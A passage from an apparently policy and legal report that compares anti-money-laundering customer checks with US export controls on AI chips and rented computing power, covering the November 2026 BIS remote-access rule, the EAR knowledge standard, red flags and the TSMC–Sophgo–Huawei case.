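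Firms in tax havens followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. One likely reason is that many havens, under foreign pressure, had begun to license and inspect these firms, while US law did not then require firms there to identify a company's owners. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers could not assign countries at random and havens differ from rich countries in other ways. Still, it suggests that supervising firms improves compliance more than publishing a rule alone.

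In a later experiment, *Banking Bad?*, the same researchers emailed thousands of banks around the world about opening accounts for companies with different levels of risk. The banks' responses varied little with the risk. A bank that replies to an email may still reject the customer later. But the system depends on banks giving more attention to riskier customers, and the researchers found little sign of this at first contact.

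### Does the money justify the effort?

The best-known attempt to compare costs with results is Ronald Pol's *Anti-money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020). Pol used estimates that crime generates about $3 trillion a year worldwide and that governments recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1 percent. He put the cost of compliance at about $300 billion a year, roughly a hundred times the amount recovered.

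Nobody has measured the world's criminal income, and the $3 trillion figure is extrapolated from rough estimates. The cost figure relies on surveys of financial firms, which would do some of the same checks anyway to protect themselves from fraud. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had already argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that the available data were too poor to show whether the anti-money-laundering system works.

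A more basic objection is that recovered money is only one possible benefit of the checks. If a bank turns away a drug dealer, or the checks deter him from trying, the system has worked but governments recover nothing. Bank records can also help convict people for other crimes. Pol's calculation leaves out these effects, and nobody has a reliable estimate of their size.

Even if Pol's figure for criminal income were three times too high, governments would still recover only 0.3 percent of that income, so the doubts about his data don't change his conclusion about recoveries. But his calculation doesn't establish that customer checks prevent almost no crime. In its April 2026 proposal on anti-money-laundering programmes, FinCEN acknowledged that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT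 Program Requirements*.

Export controls on chips are meant to deny a buyer computing power, so a refused sale can be a success if the buyer cannot get the chips elsewhere. The share of criminal money recovered would therefore be the wrong measure for chips. The results on extra payment are more worrying for chip sales, because a buyer who cannot obtain chips lawfully has a strong reason to offer more than the market price.

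### Which of these conditions hold for chips and computing power

Banks and drug wholesalers need official permission to operate. The DEA could end Masters' trade in controlled drugs by revoking its registration, without a criminal conviction. A company that resells servers or rents out computing power generally needs no such permission. BIS licenses particular exports, and it may not know of a distributor that buys inside the United States and claims to sell there.

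Supervisors can also examine a bank's files before anyone suspects a crime. The chip trade has no routine examinations of this kind, and US officials who want to inspect a data centre abroad generally need the host government's cooperation. A fault like the one in UBS's data feed could go unnoticed at a cloud provider in Malaysia until officials caught one of the provider's customers by other means.

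Banks and wholesalers also deal with the same customers repeatedly, so they can learn what is normal. Providers of rented computing power can too, by comparing a tenant's use from month to month, and they can ask about a sudden increase. Rental is the closest match to banking, and the Commerce Department borrowed the banks' term "customer identification program" in its 2024 proposal that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers.

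A chip seller has less evidence for judging an order, because a new data-centre company may place one very large order with no earlier ones to compare it with. A pharmacy that supplies an illegal market must keep reordering pills, which gives the wholesaler more chances to notice, but a smuggled chip can work for years after a single sale.

Chip sellers have one advantage over drug wholesalers, in that very few companies design the most advanced chips. If distributors told Nvidia who their customers were, Nvidia could add up a buyer's orders across distributors, much as the DEA can for pharmacies. That would make it harder for a buyer refused by one distributor to go to another. Unlike the DEA, though, Nvidia would lose revenue whenever it acted on what it found.

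A provider that copied the banks' ownership checks in full could still miss the problem with the Malaysian tenant of the Singapore data centre, because the tenant could name its owners truthfully without revealing its Chinese client. The tenant's bank might see the client's payments, but it would have little reason to connect them with restricted chips unless somebody told it about the data centre.

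## Customer checks for chips and rented computing power

### Proposals for cloud providers

In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make providers of computing power check their customers as banks do. Their scheme, set out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, and to let the government know who was training the most capable models so that it would have some warning of sudden advances. Providers would keep records on customers that used more than a set amount of computing power, and would report those that posed a high risk. The government would adjust that amount over time so that it covered developers of frontier models but not ordinary cloud customers.

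The scheme depends on what a provider can see. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, argues that a provider can measure how much computing power a job has used, and can often tell whether the customer is training a large model or running one, without reading the customer's data. Providers already hold most of the information they would need. A training run typically keeps many connected chips busy for weeks, while the load from a model answering users' requests rises and falls with demand. The operator of the Singapore data centre could therefore see that its Malaysian tenant was training a large model, but would still have to ask who the model was for.

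In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for the foreign customers of American cloud providers. The proposal would have required providers and their foreign resellers to collect a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity and identify its beneficial owners. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's training run that could produce a large model useful for cyber-attacks.

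The proposal rested on two presidential orders. Donald Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the reports on training. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for those reports. The 2021 order still gave the identity checks a legal basis, but Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office and appears not to have finished it since.

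California's legislature passed a stricter scheme in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It covered operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers. Their duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose for using the cluster, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would also have had to keep records for the state attorney general and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

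Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of their use. That objection had little to do with the bill's duties for operators of computing clusters. SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, omits those duties.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 added a red flag for providers of rented computing power to the agency's customer-checking guidance, but the government never enforced the rule.

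### Checks as a condition of selling to China

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made a buyer's own customer checks a condition of some licences to sell chips to China. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it now reviews them case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Some of the conditions protect American supply. For example, the total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

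Other conditions concern remote users of the chips. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and give it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access by military users, weapons programmes and parties on the Entity List. The exporter must also list any intended remote users who are located in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

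If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that the buyer and its tenants will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must verify too that they will not give a barred party remote access to a model trained on the chips. The buyer therefore has duties over models as well as chips, although BIS has since removed its separate control on model weights.

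BIS can check the hardware conditions much more easily than the customer conditions. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance. No comparable outsider has to test the buyer's customer checks. BIS promises to routinely confirm that the certifications are accurate, by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the data centre and its customer records are in China. An exporter may have to vouch for a Chinese company's customer checks based on that company's own description of them.

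The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies outside China. A Beijing company can therefore obtain H200s more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. The rule did not address Chinese companies that rent chips in someone else's data centre in Singapore.

### What triggers the November 2026 rule

BIS addressed such rentals in section 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale takes the announcement as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

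Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip, or a server containing one, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the item is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for restricted-country companies. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case. BIS considers applications case by case, and none of its usual licence exceptions apply.

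The requirement also applies to covered chips inside foreign-made servers. Many foreign-made products fall outside US export rules if they contain only a small share of controlled American parts, which lawyers call *de minimis* treatment. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier cannot rely on this treatment if it knows that a covered chip inside a foreign-made server will go to a prohibited use.

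The United States is the one large gap in the rule's "worldwide" reach. A chip installed in Texas has not been exported or transferred within a foreign country. Section 744.24 therefore does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States, as National Law Review points out. The gap does not extend to American companies' data centres abroad.

### Counting the chips

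An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre exceeds the limit of 12 million when it provides 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. Fewer are needed with newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, or four of its 72-chip racks.

The limit is low by the standard of earlier proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. It would take 758 H100s more than two years, running constantly at their theoretical maximum on 8-bit numbers, to perform the 10^26 operations at which SB 1047 began to cover a model. A tenant just below the limit could still do serious work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its 2024 model V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A tenant with 757 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months.

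At that figure, the Singapore data centre's two tenancies, of 500 and 300 chips, total nearly 12.7 million TPP. Neither exceeds the limit alone, so the operator needs to know whether the limit applies to each tenancy or to their total.

The wording suggests that computing power provided to different customers counts towards a single total. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the regulation measures what a data centre provides to or for "companies" with restricted headquarters, and the new definition of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) adds up the TPP of all the covered chips in a group. Neither provision gives each customer a separate allowance. WilmerHale likewise describes BIS as counting the access that companies within the rule's scope receive.

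Some evidence supports the opposite reading. In its introduction to the rule, BIS also describes the control as covering a significant volume of computing power for "an entity". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the trigger at 12 million TPP for "a" restricted-country company and advises operators to track computing power for each group of related customers. If each group had its own limit, the Singapore operator would be well within the rule.

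Counting all the tenants' chips together fits the rule's purpose better. Otherwise a data centre could rent 700 chips to each of a hundred unrelated Chinese companies and never need a licence. The operator should therefore assume its 800 chips exceed the limit. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how to count chips towards it as main issues for comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027.

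### Linked data centres and indirect customers

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between two sites that work as one. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, even if the sites are far apart and have no dedicated cable between them. If the Singapore operator moved the Malaysian firm's 300 chips to a site in Johor that shared its workloads with Singapore, the total would stay the same. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted-country customers from the rest.

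The rule deals less clearly with a tenant that splits its rentals among several operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators, for 3,500 in all, and none of the five would exceed the limit through that tenant. The company would struggle to train one large model on chips scattered this way, but it could train several smaller models or serve users. If it connected the five sites itself, they might count as linked data centres. But the operators might not know about each other, and no authority collects rental records from all of them. Banks face the same problem when a customer splits a large cash deposit into small ones, and US banking law makes that splitting an offence in itself.

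Indirect customers also count. According to Holland & Knight, BIS considers computing power to be provided "for" a restricted-country company even when the one with access is an outside customer that trains models for that company, helps train them, or provides models to it. The Malaysian firm trains models for a Chinese client, so its 300 chips count if the seller or operator has reason to know about the client, even though the firm has no Chinese owner.

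The phrase about providing models could cover much more. Suppose a Malaysian developer rents 800 H100s to build a model for hospitals across Southeast Asia, and one of its many customers is a clinic company headquartered in Shanghai. The developer is "providing" a model to a restricted-country company. BIS's description sets no minimum share of business that must come from such customers, and it does not distinguish between a model built for the Chinese customer and one the customer merely uses. Under a literal reading, all 800 chips would count. BIS may not intend that result, but a cautious operator would have to ask its tenants about their customers too.

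### When a tenant's use changes later

A seller can judge only the use it knows about at the time of sale. Section 744.24 therefore also covers a data centre that starts with permitted tenants and takes on restricted ones later. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, for which the owner or operator needs a licence. This applies even if the machines do not move, or if the operator bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

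If the Singapore operator had only the first tenant today and signed up the Malaysian firm in March 2027, it would need a licence before providing the extra 300 chips. It would also need one if a Chinese group bought one of its largest tenants, because the tenant's ultimate parent would change. An operator that checks customers only when they sign up would miss the purchase. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises suppliers to adapt their procedures to identify changes in use after delivery.

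This part of the rule resembles a bank's duty to monitor an account. But BIS has less power over a data-centre operator than the Treasury has over a bank, especially if the operator has no staff or property in the United States. BIS can put such an operator on the Entity List or block its future supply of chips. That threat matters much less to a company that intends to rent out its current chips until they wear out than to one that plans to buy the next generation of Nvidia hardware.

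### What sellers must tell and ask their buyers

Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies covered chips without a licence must notify the recipient of the rule and keep a record of the notice. Chips delivered earlier came without this notice. According to Legal 500, the notice must explain that providing more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies requires BIS's permission, and that the party making the change in use must obtain it. It must also tell that party to follow BIS's customer-checking guidance. A data-centre operator that has never dealt with US export law will find it harder to claim it did not know of the requirement after receiving the notice.

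Under a note to the regulation, exporters are also expected to obtain enough information about the data centre's own customer checks to show BIS that they did not know of a prohibited use. The information must cover whether any of the data centre's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a restricted country. According to National Law Review, BIS added this to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

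Unlike the banking rule and OFAC's test, the note sets no percentage for "ownership". A Malaysian company with a 5 percent shareholder in Beijing is partly owned from Beijing in the ordinary sense. That stake alone would not make it a restricted-country company, but the seller would still have to decide whether the stake indicated a Chinese parent or client.

These checks make most sense for a large tenant with its own block of servers and are harder to apply to a cloud service that thousands of customers share. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that workloads may move between connected sites and that intermediaries may hide who receives the computing power. A customer's use might also vary, from 100 chips on Monday to 1,000 on Thursday. The definition of aggregate TPP adds up chips but does not clearly specify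 whether the operator should count peak use, average use or the amount in the contract.

In May 2025, BIS told sellers to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. A data centre reaches the new limit with 95 servers, which draw only about one megawatt. A seller that still examined only sites above 10 megawatts would therefore miss many tenancies that now require a licence.

Katten recommends that operators get written statements from customers about how they will use the computing power, including for training models. It also recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale, and that allow the operator to audit, suspend or terminate the service. These clauses would give the Singapore operator the right to question the Malaysian firm about its client and to cut it off if it refused to answer. Without them, the operator might have to choose between breaking its contract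 and breaking the export rules.

### If the data centre refuses to answer

A data centre may have good reasons for not giving a supplier its customers' names. The list is commercially valuable, and confidentiality clauses or local privacy law may forbid sharing it. Under the rule, however, if a data centre declines or is unable to provide enough information, this is a red flag that presumptively gives the seller "knowledge" of a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before it proceeds.

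This is probably the most effective clause in the rule, because it puts the seller at risk when a buyer is secretive. Under an ordinary knowledge test, a seller may be tempted to ask as little as possible and can use the buyer's secrecy as an excuse. Nvidia and the large server makers have far more to lose than a single order, so many of them will presumably insist on answers. A data centre that wants new chips will then have to set up customer checks, even if its own government doesn't require them.

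The presumption works only where there is a supplier who can refuse the next order. It is also less effective against customers who lie than against those who don't answer. An operator that invents a list of respectable tenants has provided information, so the seller does not face the presumption unless something in the list looks wrong. If the prosecutors in the Janford Realtor case are right, the people involved made false end-user contracts, and a customer questionnaire probably would not have stopped them.

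### The deadline for existing tenants

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so an operator could lose its right to continue if BIS is slow to decide. An operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions".

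That wording is odd, because doing something without a required licence usually leads to a penalty. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also leaves "significant" undefined here, although BIS seems to mean the same 12 million TPP. An operator that took the risk would certainly find it harder to buy more chips. It is much less clear whether BIS could also fine the operator for merely continuing to serve a tenant it had before November.

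If the two tenancies count together, the Singapore operator can easily get just below the limit by taking back 43 of the 800 chips. Operators that devote most of a site to a Chinese tenant may face a harder choice because of BIS's new reading of its 2023 headquarters test. They would have to describe the arrangement in their licence applications, which could provide evidence of an earlier violation. Katten advises companies in that position to consult a lawyer before making any voluntary disclosure.

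### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a company uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. It does not qualify if it generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or incorporates a model that does.

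Anyone relying on the exception must send BIS a report that names the restricted-country company and states the amount of computing power and the checks performed. BIS therefore learns which large Chinese tenants claim the exception.

An operator would find the claim hard to verify, because the same chips can rank videos and train a language model. The measurements that Heim, Fist and colleagues describe could distinguish training from ordinary use, but recommendation systems need training too. To tell whether a tenant is training a recommendation system or a language model, the operator might have to look at the tenant's software, which many tenants would not allow.

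The exception is also drafted unclearly. The regulation excludes recommendation systems from the licence requirement without a time limit, but Katten point out that the introduction to the rule suggests operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its introduction, so the exception probably does not expire, but Katten advise operators to confirm this before relying on it.

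### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will decide applications case by case, based partly on how effective the country's export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Holland & Knight also report a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

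The licence requirement applies regardless of who rents the chips or what the seller knows about them. If the Singapore operator orders another 100 H100s for a local university, its supplier needs a licence. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, provided the supplier reports to BIS each month. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The exemption covers only this country requirement. An American cloud company in Johor can receive chips without a licence for Malaysia, but its supplier still needs a licence under section 744.24 if the supplier knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

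For these five countries, BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave. Elsewhere outside the older licensing zone, the seller decides whether it knows of a prohibited use, and BIS may never hear of the sale. The licence requirement is therefore easier to enforce than the customer checks. It is also less targeted, since it delays every lawful buyer without an American parent and encourages unlawful buyers to move to a country it doesn't cover. BIS has anticipated this and threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion.

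### Can BIS regulate computing as a service?

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". A seller already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company, even one located outside China. A company that rents the same chips for long enough can train the same model, so the government argues that renting them should face the same restriction as buying them.

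That is a good policy argument, but the legal question is whether Congress gave BIS power over the service. The Export Control Reform Act authorises BIS to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. In the January 2026 rule, BIS also cited its power to take any other action necessary to carry out the Act, provided no other law prohibits it. However, BIS itself advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity was generally outside its rules. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule narrows this position considerably without abandoning it. Ordinary cloud services that use no advanced chips remain outside BIS's rules.

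BIS's case is strongest when somebody sells new chips to a data centre known to serve Chinese tenants. A physical item crosses a border, and BIS would control that shipment because of the rental, just as it has long restricted other exports because of what the recipient will do with them.

BIS's case is weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese tenant years after buying its chips. The chips do not move, but the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user, and BIS relies on that definition. An operator could reply that the end use has not changed, since it bought the chips to rent them out and still does. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on operators that provide computing power from outside the United States, which is close to the kind of control the critics say BIS may not impose.

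The 90-day deadline has the least support because it applies to operators that have not shipped or changed anything since the rule appeared. BIS may have threatened them with future export restrictions rather than fines because it can refuse future shipments without claiming any authority over the service.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would expressly let BIS control access to chips through cloud services. BIS argued for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed this power, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale think this highlights the uncertainty about BIS's authority. Courts are usually cautious about drawing conclusions from a failed bill, since legislators may reject it or never reach it for many reasons. An agency may also ask Congress to state clearly a power it believes it already has. But BIS's support for the bill fits badly with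 its present claim that the 2023 headquarters test always covered some remote users. Morrison Foerster call that claim and others about past deployments "contestable".

A company that challenges the rule directly will have to show that Commerce clearly exceeded its powers, as Changji Esquel had to. A court may not consider whether the rule is lawful until BIS penalises an operator and the operator contests the penalty. Until then, companies that need American chips have a strong commercial reason to comply, even if they doubt that the rule is lawful.

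### How the rule compares with the proposals

The new rules adopt the proposals' basic idea that the company closest to the user should check the user. They differ in which companies must run checks and which customers they must ask about.

| Measure | Who checks | Whose details matter | When the duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal, 2023 | Providers of computing power | Customers working at the scale of frontier models | At a threshold that the government adjusts |
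| Commerce proposal, 2024 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers and their owners | When the customer opens an account |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Operators of very large clusters | Any customer, American or foreign | When a customer uses enough computing power to train a covered model |
| BIS rule, January 2026 | Exporters and buyers in China or Macau | Remote users of the exported chips | When the exporter applies for a licence under the easier policy |
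| BIS rule, November 2026 | Chip sellers and foreign data centres | A foreign data centre's customers and their links to restricted countries | Before a sale, and again if the use changes |

Egan and Heim wanted the government to receive information about risky customers routinely. Under the November rule, most of the information stays with the seller and the data centre until BIS asks for it. BIS will see licence applications, reports on recommendation systems and monthly reports on American-owned buyers in the five countries. It will not have a general record of who rents how much computing power, which it would need to find a tenant that splits its business among several operators. The rule also does not require operators to be able to shut down a customer's models, which SB 1047 would have required.

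The largest difference concerns domestic customers. Egan and Heim wanted to know who was building frontier models, and many of those developers are American. SB 1047 would have applied to American and foreign laboratories alike. The November rule makes a data centre in Singapore ask about its Singaporean customers, but only to learn whether a Chinese company owns them or is acting through them. It requires nothing of a data centre in Texas. The 2024 proposal would have covered a Chinese company that rented chips there in its own name. If the same company had rented them through a Delaware firm with American owners, the firm would have counted as a domestic customer, and the provider would not have had to ask whom the firm was working for.

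## Liability that depends on what the seller knew

Under section 744.24, the distributor that supplies the Singapore data centre needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" that the site will provide too much computing power to Chinese companies. Many other export rules also depend on "knowledge". Criminal and tort liability for helping someone else do wrong depends on knowledge too, but courts usually require proof of more than that.

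### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a person has "knowledge" of a fact if they are certain of it or have "an awareness of a high probability" that it exists or will exist. BIS can infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards facts they know or wilfully avoids learning more. The regulations treat "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of the same term, although lawyers elsewhere give those phrases a wider meaning.

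| State of mind | Meaning | What it might look like for the distributor | "Knowledge" under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The seller knows the fact | The data centre's manager says that a Beijing company will rent most of the chips | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | The seller thinks the fact is very likely and deliberately avoids confirming it | The distributor suspects this and tells its staff not to ask who the tenants are | Yes |
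| Awareness of a high probability | The seller realises that the fact is very likely | The distributor reads a tenant list full of Chinese companies and ships anyway | Yes |
| Reason to know, in the ordinary legal sense | The seller has information from which a reasonable person would infer the fact | A salesman files the list without recognising the names | Open to argument |
| Negligence | A careful seller would have asked and found out | The distributor never asks about tenants, though its competitors do | No, on the wording of the definition |

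American courts usually find wilful blindness only when a person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. BIS does not always need to prove deliberate steps, because it can also rely on a seller's conscious disregard of facts the seller already had.

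The hardest cases involve a seller that had the evidence but did not draw the obvious conclusion. "Awareness" suggests that BIS must show what the seller realised. A BIS proposal, *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), would have changed the test to what a reasonable person in the seller's situation would conclude, and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". BIS maintained that the new wording would make little practical difference because companies already treated the two phrases as equivalent.

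Under the proposal, a company that found a suspicious fact could have reported it to BIS before shipping, along with its reasons for thinking the sale was lawful. If it reported honestly, it would not have been penalised over the facts it disclosed. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. The EAR still use the older definition and contain no such protection, so a seller has to either judge for itself whether it has done enough or apply for a licence.

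A criminal conviction under the Export Control Reform Act requires more than knowledge in this sense. The violation must be wilful, which generally means prosecutors must prove the seller knew its conduct was unlawful.

### When a company knows something

A company knows only what its employees know, and an employee may have reasons to keep quiet. Cadence, the chip-design software supplier that settled with the US authorities in July 2025, had sold to a Chinese military university that ordered under another name. According to the Justice Department, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive.

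According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS part of that settlement relied on what Cadence had "reason to know", an escalation in BIS's use of the full definition. NYU Compliance & Enforcement also notes that US law has applied the same "high probability" standard since 1988 to companies whose agents pay bribes abroad. In those cases, too, a company can profit from an intermediary's conduct and avoid asking about it.

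BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer. Export Law Blog objects that the definition of knowledge does not specify when a company, rather than an employee, knows something. Courts have disagreed about a related question, whether prosecutors can add together what several employees know. One federal appeals court allowed this in 1987 in a case about a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, but another rejected it in 2010 in a case about false claims for government money. If one salesman knows about the first tenant of the Singapore data centre and another knows about the Malaysian firm's Chinese client, the distributor could reasonably deny that anyone knew both facts. That defence would be much weaker if the distributor had arranged its sales teams to keep the information apart.

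### Red flags

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how exporters should act under the knowledge standard. A seller looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden buyer, use or destination. If it finds none, it can generally rely on what the customer says and does not have to investigate. If it finds one, it must inquire, then reassess all the information. If concerns remain, it should refuse the sale or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application.

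Many of the listed flags are old and easy to understand. For example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, or a customer offers cash for a very expensive machine that buyers normally finance, or declines the installation that comes with it. Others reflect recent experience with the chip industry. A new customer may share senior managers with a company on the Entity List, or want equipment that the seller originally modified for a company that BIS has since listed.

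If goods reach a barred user, a red flag in the seller's files is evidence that the seller was aware of the risk. A red flag does not prove that the buyer is dishonest, and ignoring one is not an offence by itself. BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. It also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing salespeople to discourage customers from discussing the end use, and usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty.

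The duty to inquire depends on information that reaches the seller. BIS forbids a company from cutting off the normal flow of information but does not generally require it to seek more. The November 2026 rule's presumption about data centres that refuse to answer is an exception.

### The guidance of May 2025

*Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) lists 11 red flags for advanced chips. BIS published it on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Several red flags concern buyers that may exist only on paper, such as a customer that gives a residential address for a large order, has almost no online presence, or uses an office that is really a law firm or mail centre. The customer's English website may also differ suspiciously from the version in another language, or its address may be close to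 that of a party on a US government list.

Other red flags concern whether the customer could use the chips at all. A data centre that cannot confirm it has enough electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers may be planning to send them elsewhere. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the site or employ an independent auditor. A visit can reveal an empty warehouse, but not who rents the machines in a working data centre. To address that, BIS added a red flag for any provider of rented computing power that does not or cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

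One flag applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and another to any customer whose imports rose significantly afterwards. Together they cover a large part of the industry, because demand for AI chips grew enormously after 2022 and many data-centre companies did not exist before then. A seller that treated either flag as strong evidence would suspect most of its new customers. BIS does not rank the flags or say how much evidence is needed to resolve one, so sellers have to decide which ones matter. A seller should worry much more about a customer that lacks cooling equipment than about one that was incorporated recently.

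In the guidance, BIS also warned that supplying chips to a provider could require a licence if the seller knew that the provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Very few sellers would know the final use of a model that did not yet exist. The November 2026 rule is much easier for BIS to apply, because the seller needs to know only about the tenants and the amount of computing power.

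BIS published a companion notice on Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, that it believed had probably been made in breach of US rules. Nobody may deal in an item subject to the EAR if they know that it was involved in a violation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the notice as conferring BIS's own knowledge on industry. A company that buys an Ascend chip after the notice can hardly claim that it was unaware of a possible violation. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability-Based Enforcement* presents the May documents as preparation for more cases based on probability.

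A public notice works well for a product, because a buyer can see that it is buying an Ascend chip, but less well for customers who hide who they are. BIS can instead tell one company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a named item, customer or use now needs a licence. After that, BIS no longer has to prove what the company suspected.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC (Claims Journal, 2025). Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had stopped supplying the company in 2020. The silicon matched a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

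TSMC's liability depended heavily on what it knew. A chip made in Taiwan came under the special US controls on Huawei only if the manufacturer knew that Huawei was a party to the order or would use the chip in its products. BIS could also argue that the chip was powerful enough to need a licence for any Chinese customer, but foundries often relied on what the designer told them to judge this. BIS had warned foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use.

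TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, and in November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Huawei ordered potentially millions of chips through an intermediary, according to a 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee.

In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That would have been more than three times the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) praised the Commerce Department for holding TSMC accountable. But Commerce appears to have announced no penalty or settlement, and no public finding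 establishes what TSMC knew. The known consequences are the lost business, Sophgo's listing and a new rule for every foundry.

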